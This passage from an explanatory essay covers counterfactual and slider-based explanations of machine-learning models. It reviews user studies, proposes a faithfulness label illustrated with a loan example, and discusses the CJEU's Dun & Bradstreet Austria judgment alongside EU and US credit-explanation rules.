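The differences in test scores and satisfaction were not statistically significant. Five of the test's ten points came from questions about what the forest would do with a new case, or which change would reverse its output. The groups averaged 3.9, 3.7 and 3.9 on these questions, and guessing would score about 2. People who had studied the counterfactuals could predict the forest's behaviour fairly well, but controlling the search didn't improve their predictions.

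The group with working sliders explored about twice as much as the group without sliders, but was less likely to feel that they understood the algorithm. They also excluded a third of the features from their searches, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to simplify the task. The lower sense of understanding is evidence against the worry that a slider always gives people a false sense of understanding. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the group without sliders was overconfident, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism when they have seen little of it.

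With about 21 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 1.3 points out of 10 between two groups, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Its sliders also changed the search for counterfactuals, whereas a slider on a loan website would usually change the applicant's income directly. Every counterfactual on the screen reversed the forest's output, so the experiment can't show what people would believe if the answers were wrong.

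### Editing a bird

A second study, *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), showed 24 people explanations of how a model identifies birds from photographs. In the counterfactual version, participants could use six menus to change parts of the bird, such as making a red wing blue, and the prediction and explanation changed if the edit affected them. Other versions were static, let people hide the less important details, or named a part of the bird when they pointed at it.

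Twenty of the 24 participants found the counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning. Twelve found them overwhelming, and 11 had trouble separating the effects of different edits. Participants could make 64 different birds using six menus with two options each, and they had about two minutes with each explanation. Their ratings of how well each version helped them understand the model did not differ significantly.

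The explanations were mock-ups that the researchers made by hand to control what everyone saw. That is reasonable in a study of interface design, but it means the 20 favourable opinions are not evidence that anyone learned how a real model works. In the survey, participants identified which parts of the bird were most and least important according to the explanation, but they did not have to predict the model's output for a new bird.

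In 61 of the 72 counterfactual trials, people used the menus to change one part of the bird at a time, and they usually restored it before changing another. This is good experimental practice, but a surrogate is most likely to fail on single changes. The surrogate in the earlier loan example was right only about raising income and savings together, so a careful user who tested one slider at a time would have been more confidently wrong than someone who moved all the sliders together.

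Panigrahi and colleagues recommend letting users make only one edit at a time, so that they can see what each edit does. This would make a control easier to use but would hide cases where two facts can stand in for each other, as "smoker" and "20 cigarettes a day" might in a patient's notes. The researchers also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believed.

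### Whether people like explanations that don't help them

People can become more satisfied without understanding more. Kölmel and colleagues describe an insurance experiment by Bove and colleagues (2022) in which an interactive display made people more satisfied but no better at tests of understanding. Liu and colleagues (2021) found that people with interactive explanations did no better than the AI alone, although they rated the AI's help more highly for some models.

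Other experiments found improvements in both. People who could adjust sliders in a university admissions task run by Cheng and colleagues (2019), not the team that developed LLM Analyzer, reported better understanding and scored higher on a test of it, though they took longer. Bove and colleagues (2023) found that showing several counterfactuals for a loan decision improved understanding and satisfaction more than showing one. But interactive displays often give people more information as well as more control, and many of these comparisons can't separate the two. The Karlsruhe experiment, which tried to keep the information equal, found no benefit.

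Hong and Roth's volunteers also gained much more confidence than accuracy, but they read explanations with no controls, so sliders may not have the same effect.

None of these studies compared a faithful control with an unfaithful one that looked the same. An experiment could do this by giving three groups the same loan screen. The first group's screen would use the bank's model, the second's would use a surrogate that matches the model on past cases, and the third's would use the surrogate with a label added. Each group would predict the bank model's decisions on edited applications and rate their confidence. If the second group was as confident as the first but less accurate, the control would be misleading people, and the third group's results would show how much a label helps. Until someone runs an experiment like this, the case for labels rests on what the controls get wrong, with little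 direct evidence about how people react to them.

### What a label should contain

The list below draws together the failures and tests described so far. It is a proposal that no regulator or standards body has adopted.

| Item | What the developer states | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the answer is the system's own output, a surrogate's prediction or text that a language model wrote | All three can look the same on a screen |
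| Version and date | Which version of the system the answer describes, and when the developer last tested it | An update can make an old counterfactual false |
| Interventional agreement | How often the predicted and actual outputs matched after the same edit, and in how many tests | A surrogate can match every past case and still be wrong about the edits |
| Range of edits | Which inputs the testers changed, by how much, and whether singly or together | Accuracy can fall sharply outside the tested range |
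| What stayed fixed | The other inputs, and any internal parts that the tool froze | Users may take a statement about the software for advice about their lives |

The number of tests matters because a perfect score on a few edits is weak evidence. If a surrogate matches the system on all 20 edits in a random sample, it could still be wrong about up to 14% of similar edits, at 95% confidence. With 300 matches out of 300, the limit falls to 1%.

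If the tool reruns a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, there is no approximation to measure, and the developer can leave out the agreement score. If it reruns a language model, the label should give the number of runs and the share that produced the answer shown. If a language model wrote the counterfactual and nobody ran the altered case, the agreement entry should be "not tested".

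Controls over a model's internal state, such as TalkTuner's sliders, raise a different problem. After someone moves a slider, the label "produced by the system" would be true of the new reply but could mislead a user who wants to know why the model gave the first one. An accurate label would say that the setting changes the next reply and that nobody has tested whether the original reply depended on it. The same applies to an edited step in a chain-of-thought.

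### Two labels for the same loan counterfactual

Take the applicant from the earlier example, with an income of £36,000 and savings of £18,000. The bank's model requires an income of £40,000, while the surrogate looks for savings of £20,000. A misleading label might read:

> We would have approved your loan if your savings had been £20,000. Our explanations are 100% accurate.

The 100% is a real measurement, because the surrogate does agree with the model on every past application. The sentence about savings is false. An accurate label for the same counterfactual, with invented test results, might read:

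> This answer comes from a simplified copy of our lending model, and the model itself may behave differently. The copy predicts approval if your savings rise to £20,000 and nothing else changes. On 3 March we compared the copy with version 4.2 of the model, using 100 refused applications. In each application, we raised only the savings, by just enough for the copy to approve it. The model approved none of them.

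The score in this label covers only changes to savings. If the bank had also run 100 tests of raising income alone and 100 of raising both, the average score across all the tests would be 33%, which would not be useful to this applicant. A label should therefore give the score for the kind of change shown on the screen.

No bank would want to publish the second label, and it shouldn't have to. Once the bank has done the tests, it knows that the counterfactual is false and can replace it with one from the model:

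> Version 4.2 of our lending model refused your application. We ran it again with an income of £40,000 and every other detail unchanged, and it approved the loan. With £39,999, it refused. We may use a different model if you apply again.

This label is shorter and easier to understand than the accurate label for the surrogate. Requiring labels may help mainly because developers would have to find out which label is accurate.

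### Documentation standards and disclaimers

Existing standards cover parts of this list. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that give a model's version, date, intended uses and measured performance for different groups. A model card can be complete without mentioning how well any explanation of the model works. Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2020) comes closer, with a checklist for explanation methods that includes soundness (how truthful an explanation is about the underlying model) and how the developers validated the method. But a fact sheet describes a method in general, while the loan applicant needs to know about one counterfactual from one version of the model.

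It is also unclear whether people would act on a label. The best evidence comes from a related problem, how people respond when an AI system expresses uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. In both cases, people still relied on some wrong answers.

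A disclaimer can therefore change what people do, and small differences in wording may matter. But that experiment was about doubtful answers. A warning that an explanation describes a copy of the system is harder to get across. Some users could ignore it, and others could dismiss explanations that are true.

Sarkar's proposal that chatbots should disclaim every explanation of their own behaviour also wouldn't help anyone tell a good explanation from a bad one, because the warning would be the same on all of them. A measured score for a particular kind of edit can help people make that distinction.

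### A credit score that contradicted its explanation

European law already requires some explanations to be true of the real system. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In the underlying case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

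CK used her right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. The company gave her a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. According to this information, her credit was very good, but the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she couldn't be relied on to pay even €10 a month.

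Unlike most of the unfaithful explanations described so far, this one gave the wrong output for the original case, which was the only case that mattered to CK. It also couldn't have given her a useful counterfactual, since it implied that she had already passed.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had complied, although the company had provided nothing more. CK challenged the City's decision before another Austrian court, which asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

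The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let them understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a list of every processing step would not meet this requirement. If the actual profiling differed from what the company had told CK, the company also had to explain the difference.

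Counterfactuals are optional under the judgment. The national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for the company to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states that this "could in particular be appropriate". A commentary on consumer law, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), treats this as a required part of the explanation, but the judgment leaves that to the national court.

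The judgment doesn't mention surrogates, but a lender probably couldn't meet the "actually applied" standard with a surrogate that relies on savings when its model uses only income. A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the real model is much more likely to meet the standard, because it correctly states what would have changed the result. But a single counterfactual may not be enough, because the judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used.

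### Whether the customer can check

The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, because it feared that companies could otherwise give false explanations with no risk of discovery. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who gave the CJEU an independent opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* before it ruled, agreed that verification was necessary. He wrote that people must be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

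This comes close to requiring behavioural faithfulness. Consistency means that the stated method gives the result the person received, and a causal link means that the method produced that result. The loan surrogate is consistent with every past decision but has no causal link to any of them.

Richard de la Tour also thought that companies need not disclose their algorithms, because most people couldn't understand them. In a commentary on the opinion, AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, pointed out that an explanation simple enough for anyone to follow may leave out the detail needed to verify it. It suggested that a strict test of verifiability might push companies to use simpler algorithms, or ones designed to be interpretable, for important decisions.

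The Austrian court's own expert had proposed that the company disclose the formula, CK's values and at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, so that she could check whether the formula reproduced their scores. The Advocate General preferred anonymous examples. Either approach would have exposed an explanation as poor as the one CK received. But comparing real cases measures only factual agreement, and the loan surrogate would match the real model on all 25. Its errors would show up only if someone submitted an edited application to the real model.

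The CJEU did not repeat the Advocate General's phrase or set any other test of verifiability. CK has a right to a true explanation, but the judgment doesn't specify how she could check whether she has received one.

A company that claims the information is a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't exclude the customer's right in advance for every case that involves a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls this a first step, since consumers still can't demand the information directly. An authority with access to the model could run the edited cases itself, and a proof like ExpProof's might one day let the customer check the explanation without seeing the secret.

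### Other European rules

The GDPR right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA extended this to credit scores on which another company "draws strongly" when it decides. If an official or a loan officer exercises real judgement, the right may not apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover more of these decisions. It applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or require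 any measure of faithfulness, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. The proposal did not directly delay Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those rules. But it would postpone the rule that defines which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 relies on that definition. Whether someone can already use the right therefore depends on the final wording of the amendments.

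The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR at the same time. One would make it easier for companies to justify fully automated decisions when they enter into a contract, even if a human could have made the decision. Another would let them refuse requests for information from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal does not change the wording of the right to "meaningful information", but a lender might argue that an applicant who wants the information to contest a rejection is using the right for another purpose. These changes become law only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

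Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, also covers lenders that assess creditworthiness by automated means. The person assessed can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* connects Article 18 with CK's case.

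### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires lenders to give reasons rather than counterfactuals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, stated in a circular that lenders are not excused from this requirement because their model is too complicated to understand.

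The circular's first note, on surrogates and similar methods, said that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximations, which the note said may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. This was an unusually direct official statement that a lender must check an explanation against the real system, but it didn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate.

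The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. A circular explains how an agency reads the law, so withdrawing it left the underlying duties in place:

- The Act requires specific reasons.
- Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to give the principal reasons. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.
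- The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit score must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

None of these rules requires the lender to state what would have changed the decision. The commentary allows lenders to leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One method it accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 80, which is 12 points below that average on income and 8 below it on employment. The notice would correctly put income first. But if the applicant's income rose enough to add 12 points, the total would be 92, and the lender would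 still refuse.

The accuracy requirement applies to surrogates with or without the circular. If the bank in the loan example took its reasons from the surrogate, its notice would cite the applicant's savings, which the model never considered, and would therefore be inaccurate under the commentary on Regulation B. The bureau no longer tells lenders to validate their approximations, but a lender that doesn't validate them can't know whether its notices are accurate.
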